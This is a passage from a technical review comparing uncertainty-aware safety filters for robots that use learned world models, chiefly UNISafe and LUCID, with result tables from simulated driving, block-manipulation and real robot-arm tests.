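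In their paper, "safe" is the positive class, so a false positive is an unsafe state that the filter calls safe. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of safe states accepted and the share of unsafe states rejected. The last column of the table gives the share of simulated drives from random starting positions that had no accident.

| Uncertainty score | Balanced accuracy | Safe states accepted | Unsafe states accepted | Drives without an accident |
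|---|---|---|---|---|
| JRD | 0.941 | 93.1% | 4.9% | 96.7% |
| Variance of means | 0.930 | 88.8% | 2.8% | 93.8% |
| Estimated density of state and action | 0.929 | 98.1% | 12.3% | 76.9% |
| Ensemble of RSSMs | 0.911 | 84.6% | 2.4% | 92.5% |
| Largest predicted variance | 0.834 | 78.5% | 11.9% | 79.0% |
| Estimated density of state alone | 0.778 | 99.3% | 43.8% | 64.0% |

The JRD had the highest balanced accuracy, but it beat the variance of means by only 1.1 percentage points, entirely because it accepted more safe states. It also accepted more unsafe states, 4.9% compared with 2.8%. The paper says that methods not aimed at ignorance had higher false-positive rates, which is true of the largest predicted variance and the density estimates but not of the variance of means or the ensemble of RSSMs. Still, more drives with the JRD ended without an accident, so the fallback policy trained with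 it seems to have steered better.

Seo and colleagues attribute the small gap to the task's simplicity and low noise. The car's equations have no random term, so the test could reveal little of the JRD's main advantage.

The result depended strongly on the threshold, ε. When Seo and colleagues raised ε by 0.3, the filter accepted 56% of the unsafe states, and when they lowered it by 0.3, the filter accepted only 85% of the safe ones. This is not a large change, since the highest possible JRD for ten members is 2.30. If a noisy place had scored 0.3 above the calibrated threshold, raising ε enough to let the car through would also have made the filter accept more than half of the unsafe states.

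Another car test varied how much the training data covered unsafe states. The car had to avoid a round obstacle in the middle of the map. The training data contained 1,000 expert trajectories that avoided all unsafe states and between 0 and 1,000 random ones, some of which crashed. The table gives the balanced accuracy with and without the JRD.

| Random trajectories | Without uncertainty score | With JRD |
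|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| 50 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| 500 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Treating ignorance as a hazard helped a great deal when crashes were rare in the data, but made no difference once the random trajectories covered crashes well. With 50 random trajectories, the fallback policy also avoided a crash in 82% of 181 difficult starts in which the car faced the obstacle, compared with 63% without the uncertainty score. Over all roughly 10,000 safe starts, the two filters were about equal, at 97% and 98%.

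In the round-obstacle task, a car that swerved around the obstacle could leave the map, where there was no data but also nothing to hit. Seo and colleagues used the car's true position to switch off the uncertainty penalty there, because it would otherwise have penalized successful escapes. A real robot usually lacks this information, so its filter would have to treat harmless and dangerous gaps in the data alike.

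### Block plucking

In block plucking, a harder simulated task, the robot arm has to pull the middle block from a stack of three while the top block comes to rest on the bottom one. Seo and colleagues trained the world model on 3,000 safe and unsafe attempts by the controller the filter would later supervise. They tested each filter from 1,000 random starts. An attempt counts as unfinished if time runs out before the robot succeeds or fails.

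| Uncertainty score | Safe successes | Failures | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Filter without uncertainty score | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Variance of means | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |
| Largest predicted variance | 64% | 25% | 11% | 39% |
| Estimated density | 66% | 24% | 10% | 28% |
| JRD | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

The JRD did not have the lowest failure rate. The paper's text says UNISafe did, which is correct only if "UNISafe" includes the version that uses the variance of means. A difference between 18% and 20% over 1,000 starts could easily be due to chance.

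The difference in unfinished attempts is much too large for that. With the variance of means, the robot often avoided failure by not finishing. Of the attempts that ended in success or failure, 25% failed with the variance of means and 22% with the JRD. The JRD's advantage in this task is that it reduced the robot's usefulness far less while keeping it about as safe.

Seo and colleagues attribute the filter's caution when it used the variance of means to that score mixing noise with ignorance. This is plausible, since noise in a finite dataset does raise the score. But they did not measure how noisy the block task was, or whether the filter's additional interventions happened during noisy transitions. The share of actions replaced can't confirm the explanation either, because it also includes actions that the filter rejected for their low safety value.

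The share of unfinished attempts also depends on the controller. When the same JRD filter supervised a controller trained to imitate 200 safe demonstrations, it cut failures from 44% to 15%, but 28% of attempts were left unfinished. The variance of means left the same share unfinished with the original controller.

Seo and colleagues also tested whether the threshold is needed. They trained a controller that subtracted half the JRD from its reward at each step, so it could accept some uncertainty in exchange for progress. It failed in 63% of attempts. Adding the filter reduced failures to 26%, though a third of attempts were then unfinished. The penalty was therefore a poor substitute for the threshold in this task.

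### Jenga and an outside test

For the Jenga test, Seo and colleagues recorded 720 trajectories with a real robot arm, 90 of them failures. They then replayed the actions from 50 attempts in which the tower had collapsed. The tower fell in 8% of the replays with UNISafe and in 82% with a filter that ignored uncertainty. UNISafe replaced 19% of the actions, compared with 8% for the other filter.

This is strong evidence that the filter can prevent accidents on real hardware. But all 50 sequences had led to a collapse, so the replays do not measure how often the filter would interrupt a successful move. The test also did not include the variance of means, so it doesn't show whether the improvement required the JRD or would have come with any reasonable measure of disagreement.

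Cao and Bansal, who were developing a competing filter, tested UNISafe in another simulated task, where a robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. After training, they changed the length of the model's time step or fed it old images. Under these changes, UNISafe had the fewest failures of all the filters tested, but it left many attempts unfinished. Its score repeatedly crossed the threshold, so the fallback policy kept taking over and the arm stalled. Cao and Bansal suspect that disagreement rises more easily in a task with so many kinds of contact. They did not test whether noise or missing data caused the high scores.

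### Noise and missing data together

None of these comparisons can show how well UNISafe distinguishes noise from ignorance. The car test with different numbers of random trajectories varied data coverage but not noise. A harder version of block plucking varied the blocks' size, weight and friction, which makes outcomes less predictable from the images but may also take the robot beyond its training data. Seo and colleagues did not test the variance of means in that version.

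Seo and Bajcsy come closer to varying noise alone. In a task where a robot arm slides one block onto another, they compared random with fixed mass, friction and bounciness, using about 3,000 recordings in each case. But they did not vary how much of the task the recordings covered, and their filter detects unfamiliar states with a density model rather than the JRD.

A direct test would vary the two causes independently. The simulated car with random steering flips would suit this test, because an experimenter can choose both where flips occur and where recordings exist. The map could then include all four combinations of flips and recordings. The main measurement would be how often the filter refuses harmless turns in the recorded flip zone when its threshold is low enough to keep the car out of the unrecorded corner. A single balanced accuracy for the whole map could hide a complete failure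 in the flip zone if that zone were small.

*Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) varied the noise in several classification datasets by shuffling a growing share of the labels, and tracked the estimates of noise and ignorance. The results depended much more on the method for estimating uncertainty than on which of two image collections was used, so a good result with one ensemble may not carry over to another.

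*Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) replaces between 10% and 50% of the training labels at random and leaves the images unchanged. It then divides the percentage rise in the ignorance estimate by the percentage rise in the noise estimate. The same ratio would be useful for a safety filter, although its ideal value is not exactly zero, because more noise makes a model less certain of the average outcome if the number of examples stays the same.

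*Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026) builds the separation into the filter's certainty score. It adopts Infoprop's estimates of the noise variance σ² and the ignorance v. Its score is the average Kalman gain, which in one dimension is

σ² / (σ² + v)

A value near 1 means that ignorance is negligible, and a value near 0 means that it dominates. In a place with n recorded visits, v is about σ²/n, so the score is about n/(n + 1). After 100 visits it is 0.99, whether the place is noisy or quiet. With the numbers used earlier for Infoprop, the flip zone scores 0.99 and the unrecorded corner 0.0004, so the score ranks them correctly. But it has the same weakness as the JRD. If the ensemble predicted a noise variance of 1 in the corner, with v still 0.25, the corner's score would rise to 0.8.

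### What a low score does not certify

A low JRD means that the small networks predict similar distributions for the next latent state. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that these predictions may still be wrong, even in familiar regions. Berger and colleagues found that an RSSM's imagined sequences tend to drift back towards well-recorded regions, so over a longer sequence the error can grow while disagreement stays low or falls.

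Berger and colleagues found no such drift in an ensemble that directly predicts a simulated running robot's joint positions and speeds. When the ensemble started from an unfamiliar state, its predictions became unstable and its members continued to disagree strongly, so the warning remained. The RSSM's predicted sequence went back to looking like normal running, although the robot would actually have been doing something else. Berger and colleagues call the comparison qualitative because it rests on two-dimensional plots of selected sequences.

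New images largely prevented the problem. When the model received an image at each step and predicted only one step ahead, its position estimates stayed accurate from familiar starts, and from unfamiliar starts the error shrank as more images arrived. A filter that checks one action at a time from a new image has the same advantage. But UNISafe's value function and fallback policy learn from imagined sequences of 20 or 30 steps, with no new images to correct the predictions.

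The drift can also make a model too optimistic. Berger and colleagues generated imagined sequences from 1,000 random starts per trained model and found that the predicted rewards were systematically too high, while predictions corrected by images were accurate. They suggest that the sequences drifted towards well-recorded behaviour, which was mostly successful in these tasks. They did not test a safety filter, but a safety value learned from similar sequences could also be too high, because safe behaviour usually makes up most of a robot's recordings.

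UNISafe has some protection when disagreement starts high and then falls, because a single transition with disagreement above ε marks the whole sequence as unsafe. This doesn't help when the sequence starts in a familiar state and disagreement never exceeds ε.

The networks can agree on a wrong prediction even one step ahead. On the slippery patch in Cao and Bansal's car test, all the networks had learned the normal speed, so they agreed on a position that the car had already passed. The difference between the predicted and observed latent states rose as soon as the car entered the patch. A filter can use that difference, but only after the first wrong prediction, and a steering flip would also raise it.

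Cao and Bansal found a similar gap on a real robot arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. They replayed 20 failed throws under each of three conditions. When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, UNISafe flagged the action as unfamiliar and prevented many of the failures. When the model received images that were ten steps old, about two-thirds of a second, UNISafe prevented far fewer. In the replay they analysed in detail, its score stayed below the threshold throughout. They suspect that the delayed images produced wrong predictions that still resembled the training data, so the ensemble members did not disagree.

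## Planning for the randomness that remains

Even a perfect ignorance score would not detect the risk of a crash caused by a steering flip, so the filter has to rely on the safety value V. But UNISafe's equation for V averages over the possible next states. Suppose an action leads to a state with a value of 0.5 if the steering works and −0.9 if it flips, and flips happen 20% of the time. The average is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.22. A filter with a threshold of 0.1 executes the action, despite a 20% chance that it leads to an unavoidable crash.

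More recordings would not help, because the model already has the odds right. Raising the threshold to 0.3 would block the action, but it would also block every harmless action whose value is certain to be 0.25. Seo and colleagues list the problem among UNISafe's limitations. Their equation does not account for noise, so it optimises the expected safety violation. They suggest planning for the worst outcomes under the model's predictions instead.

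### Averages, samples and tails

Two common alternatives to averaging use samples from the model's prediction. Worst-of-N draws N next states and keeps the lowest value. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) averages only the worst X% of outcomes, for a chosen X. The table shows both methods applied to the example above and to a version in which the bad outcome has a probability of only 2%.

| Rule | Value if the bad outcome has probability 20% | Value if it has probability 2% |
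|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| Worst of ten samples | −0.9 in 89% of checks, otherwise 0.5 | −0.9 in 18% of checks, otherwise 0.5 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | −0.9 | 0.22 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | −0.9 | −0.06 |

Ten samples usually miss the rarer outcome. CVaR catches it only if the chosen share is small enough, and in practice a program has to estimate CVaR from samples too. Seo and Bajcsy's method, LUCID, searches for the bad outcome directly.

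### How LUCID finds a plausible worst case

LUCID lets an opponent, called the disturbance, replace the RSSM's prediction with a worse one, within limits.

1. The starting point is the prior p over the next latent. The disturbance may replace it with another distribution q if KL(q ‖ p) is at most ε_KL.
2. Under q, only a small share of the next latent states may look unfamiliar. A density model trained on recorded latent states scores their unfamiliarity, and a state counts as unfamiliar if its score exceeds ε_OOD.
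3. Conformal calibration sets both limits. For each held-out trajectory, the program finds the highest divergence from posterior to prior at any step, and likewise the highest unfamiliarity score. For the simulated car, each limit is the 991st smallest of 1,000 such values, so a new trajectory of the same kind has at least a 99% chance of staying within it throughout.
4. The safety policy and the disturbance then play a game, in which the disturbance moves after the policy has chosen its action:

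V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), maxₐ min_q E_q[ V(s′) ] }

Under the KL limit, the disturbance has less room to raise the probability of outcomes that the prior considers unlikely. Making an outcome of probability p certain requires a KL divergence of −ln p, which is 1.6 nats for p = 20% and 3.9 nats for p = 2%. The disturbance doesn't have to make the bad outcome certain, since the expected value in the example turns negative once q gives that outcome a probability of about 36%. This requires 0.07 nats in the 20% case and 0.76 nats in the 2% case. With a Gaussian latent, shifting the mean by Δ requires Δ²/2σ² nats, so the disturbance can shift it further where the prior is wide. The noise in the prediction therefore affects the safety value by determining which shifts fit within the KL limit.

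The familiarity limit is necessary because a latent state can be likely under the prior and still be implausible. The disturbance changes only the random latent z, so it could combine an ordinary memory h with an ordinary z that contradicts it.

Searching over every allowed distribution would take too long. Seo and Bajcsy therefore train a network that outputs changes to the prior's means and standard deviations, or to its class scores if z is categorical. Training lowers the resulting safety value and penalises any excess over the two limits. The safety policy trains against this network, which is updated more often than the policy so that it keeps up. All training happens before deployment. While the robot works, the filter only looks up the learned worst-case value of the proposed action and replaces the action if that value is zero or less.

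If the allowed set always contains the real next-state distribution, the exact solution provably never overestimates safety. But the trained networks only approximate that solution, and the penalties do not strictly enforce the limits. The calibration guarantee may also weaken in imagined sequences, because the disturbance steers them away from the kind of trajectory used for calibration.

### The car with flipped steering

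Seo and Bajcsy first tested LUCID on the car with random steering flips. The car had to avoid a round obstacle with a radius of 0.25 metres. In another version, random pushes of up to 0.3 metres per second in each direction replaced the flips. Since they knew the equations of motion, they could compute which states were unsafe under the worst possible disturbance. They also ran each filter on 1,000 action sequences, half of which would fail under that disturbance.

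In their paper, a false positive is a safe state that the filter classifies as unsafe. The UNISafe paper uses the opposite convention, so the table describes both errors explicitly.

| Method | Flips: safe called unsafe | Flips: unsafe called safe | Flips: failures | Pushes: safe called unsafe | Pushes: unsafe called safe | Pushes: failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0.6% | 13.0% | 11.4% | 0.0% | 33.7% | 21.8% |
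| Worst of ten | 5.7% | 2.6% | 6.1% | 16.2% | 1.7% | 3.4% |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 1.7% | 9.5% | 6.2% | 2.8% | 8.7% | 8.4% |
| CVaR, worst 50% | 0.7% | 16.3% | 5.7% | 0.5% | 17.5% | 19.7% |
| LUCID | 3.7% | 4.6% | 3.8% | 2.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% |

LUCID had the fewest failures in both versions, but with flips it classified states no better than worst of ten (balanced accuracy of 0.958 versus 0.959). A flip has only two outcomes, so ten samples usually include both. LUCID's advantage was larger with pushes, which can take any value in a range.

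The CVaR results in the table reflect how well the networks learned as well as different attitudes to risk. CVaR cannot exceed the average, so an exact CVaR filter would flag every state that an exact averaging filter flags. In the flip test, however, the version using the worst 50% missed more unsafe states than averaging did.

Planning for the worst case can make a filter too cautious, which these figures do not measure because the reference solution makes the same assumption. Seo and Bajcsy show that, against an opponent who sees each steering command before deciding whether to flip it, the car can do no better than drive straight. Real flips are random. If 20% of steps flip and the car steers hard left for 20 steps, it ends up turned to the left unless at least ten of them flip, which has a probability of about 0.3%. But LUCID's limits apply to each step separately. If they allow one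 flip, they allow 20 in a row, which would happen by chance about once in 100 trillion attempts. A filter of this kind can therefore refuse an action that is dangerous only after an extremely unlikely series of flips.

The next table shows how much depends on the limits. The last row uses the ordinary distance from the predicted mean, with its own calibrated threshold, instead of the KL divergence.

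| Version | Flips: safe called unsafe | Flips: unsafe called safe | Pushes: safe called unsafe | Pushes: unsafe called safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUCID | 3.7% | 4.6% | 2.3% | 6.6% |
| No familiarity limit | 38.1% | 0.1% | 75.9% | 0.0% |
| Half the KL radius | 1.1% | 13.6% | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| Twice the KL radius | 12.6% | 2.2% | 73.3% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary distance | 79.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 25.0% |

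Without the familiarity limit, the disturbance could produce imagined crashes from many states where no crash was possible. The size of the KL radius mattered almost as much, particularly with pushes.

### Block pouring with random physics

In block pouring, the simulated robot arm tilts one block so that a second slides off it onto a third. The simulator randomizes the sliding block's mass, friction and bounciness for each attempt, and the robot is not given these values. Seo and Bajcsy ran 2,000 attempts with each filter and controller. One controller was a Dreamer agent, and the other was a diffusion policy trained to imitate successful attempts.

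| Filter | Dreamer agent: success | Dreamer agent: failure | Diffusion policy: success | Diffusion policy: failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 54% | 55% | 42% |
| Averaging | 45% | 54% | 56% | 40% |
| Worst of ten | 46% | 50% | 46% | 48% |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 39% | 48% | 13% | 19% |
| LUCID without familiarity limit | 0% | 43% | 0% | 11% |
| LUCID | 73% | 19% | 63% | 24% |

Averaging barely helped. CVaR had fewer failures than LUCID with the diffusion policy, but it also prevented most successes. Only LUCID clearly raised the success rate and lowered the failure rate with both controllers.

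A further test replayed 100 successful human demonstrations under 20 different physics settings. With LUCID, 77 did not fail under any setting, compared with 11 for averaging and 10 without a filter. Across all replays, failures fell from 47% without a filter to 11% with LUCID, but successes barely changed, from 33% to 34%. LUCID mostly turned failures into unfinished attempts, whose share rose from 20% to 55%. This is partly a result of the test, since replayed actions cannot adapt after the filter intervenes.

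An RSSM could infer the block's friction once the block starts to slide, as it could with the road whose friction varies between drives. This would narrow the range of possible disturbances. Until then, the disturbance can combine the effects of high friction at one step with those of low friction at the next, which no single block would produce.

### A deterministic simulator with uncertain predictions

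Seo and Bajcsy repeated the experiment with fixed physics, so the same starting state and actions always led to the same result. They retrained the world model, filters and controllers on new recordings. With the Dreamer agent, failures fell from 56% without a filter to 39% with averaging and 18% with LUCID. Successes rose from 43% to 60% and 81%. The diffusion policy's failures fell from 51% to 35% with averaging and 25% with LUCID.

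Planning for noise therefore helped even though the simulator had no noise. The proposed explanation is partial observability combined with errors in the learned model. A slight difference in a block's angle may be hard to see in the image but still determine whether the other block falls. More caution alone would not explain the result, because LUCID without its familiarity limit prevented essentially all failures but also all successes.

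In a deterministic system, two physical states can share a latent state even though the same action is safe in one and unsafe in the other. Mootz and colleagues prove that any filter that uses only that latent state and the action must then be wrong about one of the two states. A second encoder can recover details that the first one discarded, but not details missing from the observation. In their navigation test, the filter refused fewer safe actions with a separate encoder trained only on safety labels than with either of the other two designs.

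The fixed-physics result makes it hard to count only physical randomness as noise and everything else as ignorance. An engineer who can change the camera, the encoder or the training could reasonably call part of the spread in these predictions ignorance, but for a filter with a frozen model and camera, all of it acts like noise. LUCID does not have to identify the cause, as long as the prior is wide enough for the allowed set to include what really happens. In practice, it separates uncertainty that shows up as spread in the prediction from uncertainty that doesn't.

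### Serving an egg

In a hardware test, a robot arm had to slide a sunny-side-up egg from a spatula onto a plate without dropping or flipping it. Seo and Bajcsy varied the friction by leaving the spatula bare or covering it with one of two kinds of tape. They trained the world model on 900 recordings and calibrated the limits on another 50. In the safety-filter tests, LUCID reduced failures from 44% to 13%. When they replayed the same action sequences on all three surfaces, the averaging filter prevented failures on only some surfaces, while LUCID had lower failure rates on all three.

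In another test, without a safety filter, a general-purpose robot controller proposed eight short action sequences, and the program executed the one with the best imagined result. Using the disturbance to imagine each sequence's plausible worst case raised the success rate from 35% (7 of 20 trials) to 70% (14 of 20), while ordinary imagination brought no improvement.

### Keeping ignorance in the safety margin

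LUCID keeps UNISafe's ignorance term in the margin. It searches for the worst case over the predicted noise, but counts any transition with too much ensemble disagreement as a failure. If both estimates are accurate, the filter lets the car cross the wide part of the flip zone but blocks a turn that a flip could make fatal. The ignorance term then keeps the car out of the unrecorded corner.

LUCID's familiarity limit could not replace this term, because it keeps the disturbance from pushing the model's predictions into unfamiliar states. This prevents absurd predicted accidents but also rules out a real accident unlike anything in the recordings. In the corner, the worst outcome the limit allows could therefore be familiar and harmless. None of Seo and Bajcsy's ablations removed the ignorance term, so its contribution is unknown. The worst-case search also cannot correct an ignorance score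 that noise has inflated. Such a score would block the car even if every possible flip were harmless.

Some other worst-case methods do not make this distinction. Cao and Bansal draw a ball around the predicted latent state and use the lowest safety value inside it. The ball's radius depends on recent prediction errors. This let their filter react to the unrecorded slippery patch and steer the car away from the obstacle, but frequent steering flips would also enlarge the ball. LUCID's ablation suggests that ordinary distance in latent space can be a poor guide to what is plausible, although it tested a fixed radius rather than an adaptive one.

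*Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) plans with a world model that predicts a single next state. LUCID does not apply to this model because there is no predicted distribution. A second network estimates the shape of the prediction error for each state and action, and the error's size is calibrated on held-out transitions. The planner adds up these errors over time and keeps the whole range of possible states within the safety limits and the familiar part of the latent space. In a task where a gripper had to stay below 9 centimetres while moving a cube, 94% of attempts were safe, compared with 31% for a similar planner that ignored the errors. The calibrated error combines the effects of noise, hidden details and poor training.

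### Whether the predicted spread can be trusted

LUCID assumes that unobserved disturbances widen the prior. Seo and Bajcsy justify this by noting that training matches the prior to what the encoder infers from the next image. However, an RSSM's training can also widen the prior for other reasons.

Calibrating the KL radius corrects part of this. If every predicted standard deviation is twice as large as it should be, a given miss measures only a quarter as many nats. The calibrated radius shrinks roughly in proportion, so the disturbance can shift the mean about as far as it could with the correct standard deviations. Calibration does not correct an error that varies from place to place. For example, a radius of 4.5 nats lets the disturbance shift a Gaussian's mean by three standard deviations. Where the true standard deviation is 0.1 but the model predicts 0.3, the disturbance can shift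 the mean by 0.9 instead of 0.3, and the filter may reject safe actions. In the car test, the standard deviation also had a lower bound of 0.1, so the disturbance could shift the mean somewhat even where nothing was random.

The best evidence for the assumption comes from a reversed version of the car test, in which the disturbance helped the car. A car whose steering flips only when that helps is as safe as one whose steering never flips. LUCID's safety value matched that of the car without flips at a balanced accuracy of 0.966, although every training recording included random flips. Averaging reached 0.924, and the method with ten samples equalled LUCID. Together with the worst-case results, this suggests that the prior covered both outcomes of a flip. But the flips could happen anywhere on the map, so neither test shows whether one KL radius suits both a noisy zone and a quiet road.

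The opposite error, a prior that leaves out a real outcome, is harder to correct. *StressDream* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) studied it in video world models, which turn random numbers into predicted videos. Its search adjusts those numbers until the video shows a chosen accident, while keeping them statistically typical of random draws. On 100 recorded failures of a robot arm, the search raised the share that the model predicted from 54% to 94%. When the search targeted collisions in a driving model trained without any, the resulting videos matched the description of a collision less well than random samples from a version trained on collisions. The search could find rare outcomes that the model had learned, but not an accident missing from its training data.
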